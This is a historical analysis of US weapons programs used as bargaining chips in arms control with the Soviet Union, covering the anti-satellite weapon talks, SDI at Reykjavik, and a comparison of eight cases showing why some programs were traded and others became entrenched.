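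The effect of a halt in testing would have depended on its length. *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter of a 1985 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that a short moratorium would have held up Soviet tests in space while the Americans went on working on the ground. An indefinite ban might have left the Soviet Union with the only tested weapon. The Pentagon preferred to ban tests only at high altitude, where neither side could yet attack. That would have let the United States test its weapon at low altitude and helped keep Congress interested in funding it. By April 1979 officials were considering a one-year freeze. Harold Brown told The Washington Post that it might be feasible, since neither side had tested in the past year. The United States would have given up little in a freeze, because it had nothing ready to test.

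A halt in testing would also have been easier to verify than a ban on possession. The Pentagon official Walter Slocombe warned in *Information Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (December 1977) of "potentially large payoffs from small violations". A handful of hidden interceptors could destroy satellites that American forces depended on. Turner's staff conceded that they had not shown that intelligence would give the United States enough warning to respond.

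Soviet leaders were more interested in the Space Shuttle than in the homing vehicle. When Carter proposed talks in November 1977, Brezhnev asked to include the shuttle, which the Air Force planned to use to launch military satellites. A shuttle could approach another country's satellite and perhaps remove it from orbit, and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban displacing satellites as well as damaging them. But the United States was counting on the shuttle to launch most of its future satellites and would not trade it away.

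The two sides also disagreed about which satellites to protect. Moscow proposed a bilateral agreement that covered only American and Soviet ones. Washington accepted this for an interim agreement but wanted other countries to be able to join. It also refused any wording that would leave a satellite "in which it has an interest" open to attack, even if another country owned it.

By May 1979 the hardest issue was a Soviet demand for an exception allowing attacks on a satellite that was itself committing a "hostile act". In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*, Buchheim (1979), the chief American negotiator, reported a long argument about this with his Soviet counterpart, Khlestov. Khlestov said that a country might have only minutes or hours to stop such a satellite, while withdrawing from the treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim replied that he could not take seriously a monster that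 might suddenly "devour the whole city of Cleveland". He said the United States would see the Soviet Union building one, and there would be time to consult.

The Americans had themselves used the phrase "hostile act" in February 1978, but they dropped it after Helsinki because it might oblige a country to go to war over a treaty violation. On 17 May, Vance told Ambassador Dobrynin that the Soviet exception would make the agreement "hollow", since either side could set the treaty aside by claiming to be the victim, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*. He was right about the wording, though the Soviet worry was not absurd for a treaty of unlimited duration. The delegations had by then begun a joint draft, but they adjourned on 15 June to consult their governments and never met again.

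### Why the talks stopped

Townsend writes that the two countries nearly signed a treaty before the invasion of Afghanistan derailed it. A review from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, attributes the failure to disagreements over verification. The State Department's *Preface* to the published records cites technical definitions and the shuttle, and adds that the crises in Iran and Afghanistan drew Carter away from arms control outside SALT.

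The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan can explain only why the talks did not resume. It came six months after the Vienna round ended without resolving the hostile-acts exception. SALT II probably contributed to the delay. Vance had hoped to finish in time for the summit at which Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June. After that there was no new deadline, and the administration had a difficult treaty to get through the Senate. Disagreement in Washington had also delayed the start of the talks, which first met in Helsinki more than eight months after Carter chose a comprehensive ban.

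The unfinished American weapon did more to limit what the talks could achieve. Moscow would not discuss giving up an interceptor it had for a weapon that the United States had never flown, and its interest in the shuttle suggests that it feared the shuttle more. A Soviet draft treaty of August 1981 also suggests this. It would have banned weapons in orbit, including any on reusable piloted craft, but allowed both sides to keep interceptors launched from the ground or from aircraft, such as the American F-15 weapon. The White House aide William Stearman (1981), in *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, agreed with State Department analysts that the shuttle's performance on its first flight had probably prompted the proposal. In 1979 the two sides could have agreed on a promise not to interfere with satellites, but almost certainly not on the dismantling that Carter wanted.

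### A Soviet moratorium and an American hit

The Soviet Union resumed anti-satellite tests in 1980 and held the last one in June 1982. In August 1983 Andropov told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. He also offered to eliminate existing systems and ban new ones, which was close to what Carter had sought in 1977. Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, attributes the new Soviet interest in a ban to Reagan's call that March for a defence against missiles. Many of the same technologies could destroy both satellites and missiles, so limits on one type of weapon would have hampered the other. The American homing vehicle was also nearing its first flight, which may have added to Soviet interest.

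Some Americans dismissed the moratorium, and Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs* called it a sham because only the Soviet Union had put test weapons of this kind into orbit. A country that has finished its tests loses little by stopping, as the United States had shown when it offered to ban MIRV tests in 1970. But Andropov had also offered to dismantle the interceptor, and Reagan did not explore whether he meant it. In March 1984 the administration told Congress that it had found no further limits in the overall American interest. It cited the difficulty of verification and the same Soviet targeting satellites that had worried Ford's panel. Bateman adds that Reagan would accept no limits on military activities in space because of what they would mean for missile defence.

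Congress put conditions on the weapon, as it was doing with MX. For the 1984 budget year it barred tests against objects in space unless the president certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban. For 1985 it allowed at most three tests, none before March, and again required a certification. The House had wanted a simpler rule that barred American tests unless the Soviet Union or another foreign power tested first.

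On 13 September 1985 an F-15 launched the weapon, which destroyed Solwind, an American satellite that was still observing the Sun. Congress responded in December by banning further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing. It renewed the ban in the following years, and the Soviet Union did not resume its tests. The Air Force could still fire the weapon at empty points in space, but not at another satellite. The program's estimated cost had meanwhile risen about tenfold, to more than $5 billion, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1988.

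### What the United States got for its restraint

The United States gave up its weapon without a treaty, and the Soviet Union kept its interceptor. In May 1985 a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, claimed that his country had also developed a direct-ascent interceptor. The United States also gained nothing against the satellites that tracked its ships, the original reason for the program. Rising costs might have led the Air Force to cancel the program even without the ban.

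But the Soviet Union stopped testing for the rest of the decade, which helped the United States because it relied so heavily on satellites. Without tests, Soviet engineers could not make the interceptor much more reliable or trust a version that reached higher orbits. Congress had also made the ban depend only on tests, because American sensors could detect a test in space but not an interceptor in a warehouse. The arrangement resembled the nuclear testing pause that Schelling had described.

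Andropov, however, announced the Soviet moratorium more than two years before the American ban, so Congress did not obtain it. His successors kept to it even after the United States destroyed the Solwind satellite. At most, the ban gave them a reason to continue. They also hoped to stop Reagan's missile defence program and win over Western opinion, and might have refrained from testing whatever Congress did. The mutual restraint was a real but modest gain, and the American weapon was probably only part of the reason for it.

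Steve Weber's *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.–Soviet Arms Control* (1991) compares this case with ABM and MIRV. He argues that the superpowers cooperated only when one of them held back first and made its restraint depend on the other's. The congressional ban fits that pattern better than Carter's policy, since Carter had lifted the limit on American tests to look determined. The fit is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was already holding back by 1985. Safeguard also fits Weber's argument poorly, because the United States was building two sites while it negotiated the ABM Treaty.

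In April 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles against satellites. A growing number of countries made the same pledge, but Townsend found in late 2024 that Russia, China and India, the other three countries with proven weapons of this type, had shown no interest in joining. Unlike the 1985 ban, the American pledge did not depend on what those three countries did.

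## A program its owner would not sell: the Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan refused to limit anti-satellite weapons partly to protect a much larger program, the missile defence research called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve Soviet strategic weapons and later abolish them if the United States did the same and kept its work on space-based defences inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan turned him down. Within five years the Soviet Union had signed treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles without any limit on SDI. Congress and President Bush were meanwhile scaling the program back.

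### What Reagan announced and what it cost

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would investigate how to make nuclear ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete", as quoted by the GAO, Congress's audit office. He had no weapon to show, and the Pentagon did not set up an office to run the program until a year later. The Pentagon described the program to Congress as research that would lead to a decision on whether to build defences at all.

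SDI planners wanted to attack missiles at every stage of flight: while the engines burned, while the warheads coasted through space and as they fell towards their targets. The best time to attack was while the engines burned, because destroying a rising missile also destroys all its warheads. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and the missiles would have launched from deep inside Soviet territory, so many of the proposed weapons would have needed to orbit. Researchers worked on lasers and other beam weapons, small interceptors and tracking satellites. *Aaron Bateman, Weapons in Space*, a review of Bateman's history of the program, describes SDI as an umbrella over several projects to which people attached contradictory purposes, including use as a bargaining chip.

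The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*.

| Budget year | President's request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Congress cut every request, providing about three-quarters of what presidents asked for over the nine years, but it still raised the budget every year until 1991. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* puts total spending since 1985 at $30.4 billion, including Department of Energy spending.

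### Different aims inside one administration

Paul Nitze, who had tried to settle the missile dispute on his walk in the woods, became Secretary of State Shultz's chief arms control adviser after the 1984 election. *The Strategic Concept*, a later chapter of the historian James Graham Wilson's biography of Nitze, reports that he suggested "forgoing some aspects of SDI". He was willing to limit the research to get a treaty on strategic weapons. In June 1985 he told Ambassador Dobrynin that the United States would need less defence if both sides had fewer offensive weapons.

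Nitze also set public tests for any deployment. A defence had to work, survive an attack and be cheaper to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it. A defence that failed the cost test would also have been a weak bargaining chip, since Moscow could have overcome it for less. Daniel Graham, a retired general who lobbied for missile defence, complained that Nitze's tests were meant "to kill—not to enhance" SDI's prospects. The biography argues that Nitze wanted both countries to move gradually from missiles to defences, not just something to trade. But he seems to have regarded SDI's size and pace as negotiable.

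Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, is often grouped with Nitze as someone who saw SDI as leverage for deep Soviet cuts, but his conduct in office was less consistent. He pressed Reagan to bring Nitze into the White House, but in October 1985 he suggested on television that the administration would adopt a new reading of the ABM Treaty that gave SDI much more freedom.

That reading came from the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Weinberger and his assistant secretary, Richard Perle, suspected Nitze of planning to give SDI away. Weinberger had hired Philip Kunsberg, a former assistant district attorney from New York, to re-examine the treaty. Kunsberg concluded that it did not ban developing and testing defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, a view that became known as the broad interpretation. Under the traditional, narrow interpretation, the treaty's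 ban on testing space-based systems covered lasers too. Many European allies objected to the change. Reagan decided on 11 October that the broad interpretation was justified but that the United States would keep to the narrow one for the time being. Shultz said the narrow one allowed all the tests the country then planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

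Reagan wanted both SDI and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Dam, Shultz's deputy, called SDI and deep reductions "articles of faith with the President" and worried that nobody had worked out how they fitted together. Reagan proposed to reconcile them by sharing the benefits of the defence. In a letter to Gorbachev on 25 July 1986, he suggested that both sides limit themselves to research, development and testing for five years. A country that then wanted to go further would offer to share the benefits, provided both agreed to eliminate their ballistic missiles. If they could not agree on sharing within two years, either could deploy after six months' notice.

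### Two days in Reykjavik

The summit opened on 11 October. The table summarises the main proposals, using the texts in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) and the department's records of the conversations.

| Time | Proposed by | Offensive weapons | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October, morning | Soviet Union | Halve strategic arms; no intermediate-range missiles in Europe | No withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for ten years; space-based parts tested only in laboratories |
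| 11 October, afternoon | United States | 6,000 warheads on ballistic missiles and air-launched cruise missiles; 100 intermediate-range warheads each in Europe and 100 outside it | A treaty to eliminate ballistic missiles and share defences |
| 12 October, afternoon | United States | Halve strategic arms by 1991; no ballistic missiles by 1996 | Only work the ABM Treaty permits for ten years, as long as the cuts continue; then freedom to deploy |
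| 12 October, afternoon | Soviet Union | Halve strategic arms by 1991; none by 1996 | The same as on 11 October |
| 12 October, after a break | United States | Halve strategic arms by 1991; no ballistic missiles by 1996 | No withdrawal for ten years; work the ABM Treaty permits; then freedom to deploy |

On the first afternoon Gorbachev proposed halving every type of strategic weapon, including the heavy SS-18 missiles that most worried the Americans, to end years of argument about sub-limits. He handed Reagan a sheet of figures and said, according to the State Department record, "let us cut this in half". Reagan replied that Moscow would still be ahead, because it had started with more. Nitze and Marshal Akhromeyev worked on the problem through the night. Akhromeyev left at two in the morning to consult Gorbachev, then returned and accepted equal final ceilings.

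On Sunday morning the leaders agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe and limit each side to 100 warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev then asked when the Americans would start making concessions of their own. He insisted that his proposals were a single package, so the agreement on missiles depended on the ABM Treaty. Reagan objected to the linkage, and for a while both men talked as if the meeting had failed.

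By the last session, the two sides had almost closed the gap on timing, with both accepting ten years. Moscow had earlier asked for a fifteen-year commitment to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reykjavik*, while Reagan's July letter would have allowed deployment after about seven and a half years.

They still disagreed about what to abolish in the second five years. The American text would have abolished only ballistic missiles, leaving the United States its bombers and cruise missiles. Gorbachev wanted to include every strategic weapon. Reagan went further and said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

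Only the testing of defences remained unresolved. Gorbachev said that if the United States intended to observe the treaty, it should be willing to write the word "laboratory" into the agreement. Otherwise the United States could spend ten years perfecting a defence in space while both sides gave up the missiles it was meant to stop. He offered to allow mock-ups and prototypes, and said he was not trying to bury SDI. Reagan replied that researchers eventually had to test their work outdoors.

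Reagan also said that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI and that conservative critics were already attacking him. He asked Gorbachev to drop the word as a personal favour. According to the State Department, Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but would look like a fool in Moscow if he accepted tests in space. They parted without an agreement. Reagan wrote in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," a line Klein quotes on History.com.

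Reagan's public promise to pursue SDI made it hard for him to back down. He had offered terms for giving up the missiles in Europe, but he had never named a Soviet concession that would end SDI, and by October 1986 he would not give it up even in exchange for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

### What each side would have given up

Reagan had already agreed not to deploy a defence for ten years, and he told Gorbachev that the United States might never build one because of the expense. They disagreed about whether to limit tests to the laboratory. Nitze later found no persuasive evidence that the United States could begin to deploy a worthwhile system by 1994. Drawing on Soviet documents, Podvig reports in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that a Soviet commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov thought even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. If these forecasts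 were right, limiting tests to the laboratory would have held up experiments without delaying a working defence by the full ten years. But Reagan had reason to fear that Congress might stop paying for a program that could not test its weapons in space.

The Soviet demand was also less fixed than it seemed in Reykjavik. Notes of a Politburo meeting on 30 October show Gorbachev and Shevardnadze discussing a new position that would allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, write that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. This overstates the shift, because the new position still banned tests in space, which the two leaders had argued about. But it was fairly close to the narrow interpretation, which Shultz had said was sufficient for the planned tests. Shultz refused to discuss what the treaty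 allowed when he met Shevardnadze in Vienna in November. In a later conversation recorded by the State Department, Velikhov suggested to Nitze that the two countries set numerical limits on tests and allow everything below them. The two sides may therefore have been able to compromise with a smaller concession from Reagan than the one he had refused.

Reagan's own government might not have carried out the bargain either, even if he had accepted it. When he asked the military chiefs to plan for a world without ballistic missiles, the Army estimated that completing its modernisation in time would cost $180 billion. The chiefs eventually reported that the United States could make the change by 1996 without more risk or without more cost, "but not both", according to Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*. In April 1987 the new national security adviser, Frank Carlucci,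 recommended that Reagan do no more work on the idea unless Moscow moved towards it.

Sharing the technology would have been harder still. Reagan was trying to keep the program without harming the Soviet Union, but a later president would have had to hand over the technology, probably against strong military opposition. Gorbachev pointed out that the United States would not even share milking machines. During the overnight talks, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that Gorbachev could have accepted the offer and left it to the United States to keep its promise. This might have embarrassed Reagan, but it would not have protected the Soviet Union if he or his successor had failed to share the technology.

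### Treaties without a trade

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the link between SDI and intermediate-range missiles, largely for political reasons. Podvig thinks a set of relatively cheap countermeasures, which the Soviet government approved that summer, gave its leaders the confidence to pursue wider reductions. In his view, Moscow effectively dropped the SDI issue in late 1987, but it formally kept START tied to missile defence until September 1989. That month Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming that the Soviet Union would sign START without a prior agreement on missile defence, though it kept a right to reconsider if the United States broke the ABM Treaty.

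SDI was shrinking by then. The Democrats had won the Senate in November 1986, and Senator Sam Nunn led a campaign against the broad interpretation. Under Bush the program turned to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put small interceptors in orbit. Savranskaya (2025) says in *Review Essay 124* that it never worked in tests. Congress cut the 1991 budget by more than a quarter. That year the administration gave up on stopping a massive Soviet attack and settled for protection against limited strikes. In May 1993 President Clinton's defense secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. The United States received no Soviet or Russian concession in return for any of these reductions.

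SDI met the condition of demand better than any weapon discussed so far, at least in 1985 and 1986. Soviet leaders feared that a defence would weaken their ability to retaliate, and that weapons in space might also attack satellites or targets on the ground. Savranskaya adds that Gorbachev knew Soviet computer technology was too weak to win a race in space. The Soviet defence industry was also using SDI to demand a similar program, and an agreed limit would have helped Gorbachev resist.

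But Reagan would not give up the program while he was president. He valued keeping it (K in the earlier illustration) more than any concession Gorbachev could offer. K fell after Reagan left office, when Congress and Bush were more willing to do without a full defence. By then Soviet leaders expected SDI to do them less harm, and they had found less burdensome ways to counter it than making concessions. The United States became willing to give up most of the program only after Moscow had stopped offering anything for it.

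### Whether SDI helped the negotiations

Two days after the summit, the National Security Council staff drafted talking points claiming that SDI had brought the Soviets back to negotiations. The draft, quoted by the State Department, called the program "the necessary lever" for reductions in ballistic missiles. Some evidence supports the claim. Moscow proposed talks on space weapons in June 1984, Gorbachev offered his largest cuts in a package with limits on SDI, and Savelyev and Detinov recalled that the program troubled Soviet leaders. But the staff was defending SDI just after the program had prevented an agreement, and the Soviets had proposed banning weapons in space before Reagan's speech.

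Podvig tested the claim against the papers of Vitaly Kataev, the Communist Party official who described the origins of the SS-20. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission met about twenty times in the third quarter of 1983, and none of those meetings dealt with a subject linked to SDI. Soviet planners did not specifically assess the program until about 1985, after the two governments had agreed to resume talks. When Moscow returned to the talks, it did not significantly change its 1983 positions on missiles, though it might have if it had been trying to trade concessions for limits on SDI. One official's files cannot show everything that Soviet leaders discussed, but they are better evidence for 1984 than later memoirs.

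Podvig concludes that SDI was an obstacle. The clearest support comes from Reykjavik, where the agreement on intermediate-range missiles collapsed within hours because of the laboratory dispute. Gorbachev revived it four months later, and the final treaty eliminated the 200 warheads that the Reykjavik terms would have left, so the delay did the United States little harm. A treaty on strategic weapons took longer. Reagan had proposed a limit of 6,000 warheads and accepted a Soviet figure of 1,600 missiles and bombers in October 1986, and the treaty of July 1991 included both limits. SDI was only one cause of that delay, because negotiators also had to agree on how to count and inspect the weapons.

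Others doubt that SDI made much difference either way. Most of the Soviet projects presented as answers to it had begun earlier, and Podvig finds no evidence that the response put a measurable extra burden on the Soviet economy. He also finds no sign that Soviet leaders considered trading strategic forces for limits on SDI. Gorbachev's package at Reykjavik did link the two, but he wanted the reductions for their own sake and regarded limits on defences as the condition that made them safe. On this reading, he was not offering the cuts in exchange for the limits, and he could make them without the limits once he no longer thought SDI a serious danger.

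The strongest evidence that SDI delayed an agreement comes from the period between Reykjavik and February 1987, when Gorbachev explicitly held back an agreed missile deal because of it. SDI can more plausibly explain why space was on the agenda when Moscow returned to talks in 1984 than why Moscow returned at all.

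## Why some programs were traded and others became entrenched

Reagan refused to trade SDI when Moscow wanted limits on it, and Congress later cut it without getting anything in return. The table compares that case with the other seven, scoring each on the five conditions in the years when a trade was most likely. Under "No cheaper answer", a yes means Moscow had no cheaper way to deal with the weapon than to make a concession.

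| Weapon | Demand | Credibility | Expendability | No cheaper answer | Enforceable exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, 1970–72 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Traded in the ABM Treaty |
| MIRV, 1969–70 | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Partly | Deployed; Soviet Union followed |
| Cruise missile, 1975–79 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Deployed, with limits in SALT II |
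| MX, 1983–85 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | 50 deployed; retired by 2005 |
| Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles, 1981–87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Traded in the INF Treaty |
| Neutron bomb, 1978 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Deferred for nothing; stockpiled from 1981 |
| Anti-satellite weapon, 1978–79 | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No treaty; cancelled in 1988 |
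| SDI, 1985–86 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Kept, then cut for nothing |

These scores are judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended, and several could easily move by a step. Still, every weapon except the two that the United States traded has at least one "No" in its row, most often for expendability. The United States valued MIRV, the cruise missile, MX and SDI more than anything Moscow was likely to offer in return. Carter was willing to give up the neutron bomb, but Soviet leaders had good reason to think they would never have to face it. They also had little interest in stopping the American anti-satellite weapon, which had not yet flown.

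Demanding very large concessions did not by itself rule out a deal. In 1983 Senator Percy compared the concessions sought in exchange for MX to the zero option, according to a press clipping in the Reagan Library (2024). In each case the Soviet Union would have had to scrap hundreds of its best missiles. Gorbachev accepted the zero option partly because Soviet leaders feared Pershing II. They had less to fear from MX because its silos were vulnerable.

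Opposition at home also mattered. The 1982 article in The Christian Science Monitor treated ABM, which had met strong opposition, as the exception to a rule that bargaining chips "lead to agreements to arm rather than to arms control agreements". The INF Treaty was a later exception and fits the pattern fairly well, because the missiles had provoked mass protests in the countries due to host them. But the neutron bomb also met fierce opposition, and Moscow conceded nothing in return for it, because the opposition made deployment unlikely. Safeguard and the missiles in Europe had many opponents too, but the United States was visibly building them.

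### How a program stops being tradeable

A program justified as tradeable becomes entrenched as it gains users, money and purposes, until its holder will no longer trade it. Hayes described this in 1974 as momentum, which comes partly from officials and officers who see the program as a personal or professional achievement. A weapon also attracts believers, and SDI had many. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) contrasted policy makers who wanted to trade the program for cuts in Soviet missiles with those who saw it as the first hope of preventing nuclear holocaust. People in the second group, including Reagan, had no reason to say what they would trade it for.

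The armed services are usually the most important users. A service that never asked for a weapon may find missions for it once it is funded, as happened with the cruise missile. Kissinger, who had supported that missile as a bargaining chip, said he was surprised that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with it. Scoville, who had worked on arms control in government, found such naivety hard to understand in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977).

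A service may also want a weapon to protect its own role. Washington Monthly traced MX to the Air Force's worry that Congress would stop building large land-based missiles, which were becoming vulnerable, and put new missiles on the Navy's submarines instead. The magazine attributed MX more to Washington politics than to military conditions. That explanation gives too little weight to the real fear of Soviet ICBMs, but it helps explain why the Air Force kept asking for MX even though it had no safe place to base it.

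Hayes noticed a similar effect with old weapons. To get a concession in exchange for B-52 bombers or troops in Europe, officials first had to argue that these forces were indispensable. Once they had persuaded the public, they could not easily withdraw the forces.

Contractors gain from a program whether or not the talks succeed, and legislators with factories in their districts have a reason to vote for it. Hayes mentions civilian interest groups but gives no figures, and the American cases offer little direct evidence that jobs decided a vote. In the clearest example, Soviet design bureaus and factories pressed the party leadership to approve the SS-20.

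Past spending on a weapon reduces the cost of finishing it, which is a sound reason to continue and is why K rose from 20 to 70 in the earlier illustration. But officials also treat past spending as a reason in itself, as the Scowcroft Commission did when it argued against cancelling MX. This reasoning makes a program harder to cancel with each budget, even if the weapon turns out to be worth less than it would cost to finish.

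Supporters can also argue against cutting a weapon while talks are going on. Nixon and Kissinger used this argument to defend American troop levels in Europe, saying a withdrawal would leave the Warsaw Pact no incentive to reduce its own forces. Hayes objected that this argument let them avoid showing what the troops were for. Billingslea defended nuclear modernisation in the same way in 2020. Woolf replies that, by this reasoning, every program is necessary until an agreement is complete.

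Scoville exaggerated when he wrote that apparently no program, however marginal, could be stopped during negotiations. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber a few months later, during SALT II, and Congress halved the planned MX force during START. Both decisions show that the bargaining-chip argument can fail to protect a program, though neither brought a Soviet concession.

Talks take so long that a program protected in this way usually has time to become a finished weapon. MIRV was still in development when American officials prepared their first positions for SALT in 1968. Scoville calculated that by early 1977 the United States had about 1,000 missiles fitted with it. The only limit the two governments had agreed on, at Vladivostok in 1974, would have allowed 1,320.

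Delay can have the same effect after a treaty is signed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but only from 31 March 1976. According to Scoville, the United States had carried out three tests above that limit in the previous three years, and it carried out 15 more before the ban began. Weapon developers also used the treaty to justify asking Congress for extra money.

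American agencies argued about this problem during the anti-satellite talks. According to an article in the Reagan Library's files, the Air Force wanted to develop an interceptor first, as a bargaining chip, while other agencies thought further development would prevent any limit. Both positions were reasonable, because the weapon was too far from completion in 1978 to interest Moscow, but once finished, it would have had the Air Force as a user.

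### Trident and the B-1 as the price of SALT I

Presidents sometimes gain support at home for arms control treaties by funding new weapons. Scoville writes that John F. Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to win wide support for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested more often than before. Nixon made a similar bargain in 1972.

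The SALT I agreements affected no American offensive program then under way, as Kissinger's office acknowledged. Yet Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon, according to a transcript published by the State Department, that Defense Secretary Laird had said he "couldn't support ratification unless he got what he wanted" on the B-1 and the Trident submarine. A critique from the period, in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), reports that Laird and the Joint Chiefs found the agreements acceptable only with vigorous research, continued modernisation and money for the B-1 and the submarine.

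The White House supported these demands. In its notes for the Moscow summit, Kissinger's office asked Congress for early approval of the agreements and "strong support" for the B-1, Trident and an ABM site at Washington. The Navy did not expect the first Trident submarine until the 1980s, and the office estimated that a maximum effort would bring it forward to 1978 or 1979. Scoville reports that Nixon endorsed a faster schedule to win over the Joint Chiefs, and that money saved on ABM often went into offensive weapons.

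Both programs existed before the treaty, and the bargain sped them up and protected them. Nixon may also have conceded more than he needed to. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously, although the vote might have been much closer if the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs had testified against it.

The same weapons were also supposed to help in the next negotiation. According to Kissinger's office, Soviet interest in SALT II would grow as the American programs neared completion. The United States could use the new submarines to replace old ones or to enlarge the fleet, depending on whether it got a further agreement. Trident was therefore both a bargaining chip with Moscow and a concession to the Joint Chiefs. These purposes conflicted, because a president who traded the submarine away would take back what he had promised the military for supporting the first treaty.

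Kissinger considered giving up Trident or the B-1 in 1973 and 1974, but no trade followed. By then the programs had become hard to stop. According to the OSD Historical Office, Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, expected a short tenure and chose to adapt weapons already in development, even when he thought them too expensive. Carter canceled the B-1, but Reagan revived it, and Trident submarines remain in service.

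Carter made a similar concession for SALT II. His officials had been sceptical of MX in 1977 and 1978, but The New York Review of Books reported that they came to see the missile as a "bargaining chip" with senators who opposed the treaty. Carter announced its development on 8 June 1979, ten days before he signed SALT II. Time's *To Rebuild the Image* likewise described the decision as partly an attempt to make the treaty politically palatable. The Air Force deployed the missile even though the treaty never took effect.

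### Does building weapons bring rivals to the table?

In 1977, Scoville proposed reversing the usual order, so that a government would first stop or cut back a program and then negotiate to make the restraint permanent. He pointed out that Kennedy halted atmospheric tests in 1963 and had a test ban treaty two months later. Nixon ended American biological weapons programs in 1969, and an international convention against such weapons followed in 1972.

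Costlow finds no good example of unilateral cuts leading to nuclear arms control. The United States retired its nuclear-armed Tomahawk cruise missile in 2010, and he sees no sign that this influenced Russia's modernisation of its tactical weapons. Scoville's examples do contradict the broader claim that restraint never works, but they are weaker than they look. The 1963 test ban allowed both governments to keep testing underground, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making biological weapons after it joined the convention banning them. Scoville himself observed that the treaties banning nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed were easy because neither side really wanted to put them there.

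Cooper compares arms control to selling a house. A seller who seems desperate gets a worse price, and a government that keeps appealing for arms control to avoid an arms race may get a worse deal. Costlow adds that having comparable weapons makes a like-for-like exchange possible, as in the INF Treaty. He also thinks working production lines discourage cheating because the United States could respond quickly, though he admits there are few historical examples.

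Costlow cites James Miller, a Pentagon official under President Barack Obama, who recalled that when the administration proposed talks on tactical nuclear weapons, Russian officials asked why they should negotiate when the Americans had nothing "going on in this arena". This is good evidence that Moscow saw little to gain from talks, but it does not show that a new American weapon would have been enough to make Russia give up its large lead.

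Woolf objects that supporters of this view start with a successful treaty and then look back for military spending that came before it, which leaves out build-ups that no treaty followed. Even when a treaty did follow, the spending may not have caused it or even been necessary, since Soviet leaders had other reasons to negotiate, such as their own budgets and domestic politics.

Cooper replies that correlation often does indicate causation. He points out that Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain the ABM Treaty or the Soviet agreement to resume talks in January 1985, since both came before it. He also suggests that the cost of the arms race may have helped Gorbachev rise to power, which is possible, but he offers little evidence for it. He accepts that domestic politics and individual leaders matter but thinks Woolf gives too little weight to military leverage.

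They are partly arguing about different claims. A build-up might bring a rival to negotiate even if the holder never gives up any of the new weapons. Cooper and Costlow mainly defend that claim, while the table shows whether the United States exchanged a particular weapon for a concession. Costlow recommends modernising nuclear forces for deterrence and regards better prospects for arms control as a useful by-product. But officials who justify a program on deterrence grounds will find it hard to give up. The program might persuade Russia to negotiate and still leave American negotiators with little to offer.

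### What eight cases can show

Counting programs is fairer than counting treaties, because it includes the failures. The United States traded two of the eight weapons. If these were independent cases drawn at random, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 3 to 65 per cent. But they were not independent, since every case involved the same two countries and several overlapped. Gorbachev's rise, for example, affected the missiles in Europe, START and SDI.

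The pattern in the expendability column could also be due to chance. Only three of the eight weapons score a clear "Yes" in that column, and both traded weapons are among them. If two of the eight had been traded at random, both would have come from those three about 11 per cent of the time (3 of 28 possible pairs). Scoring the weapons with hindsight weakens the evidence further.

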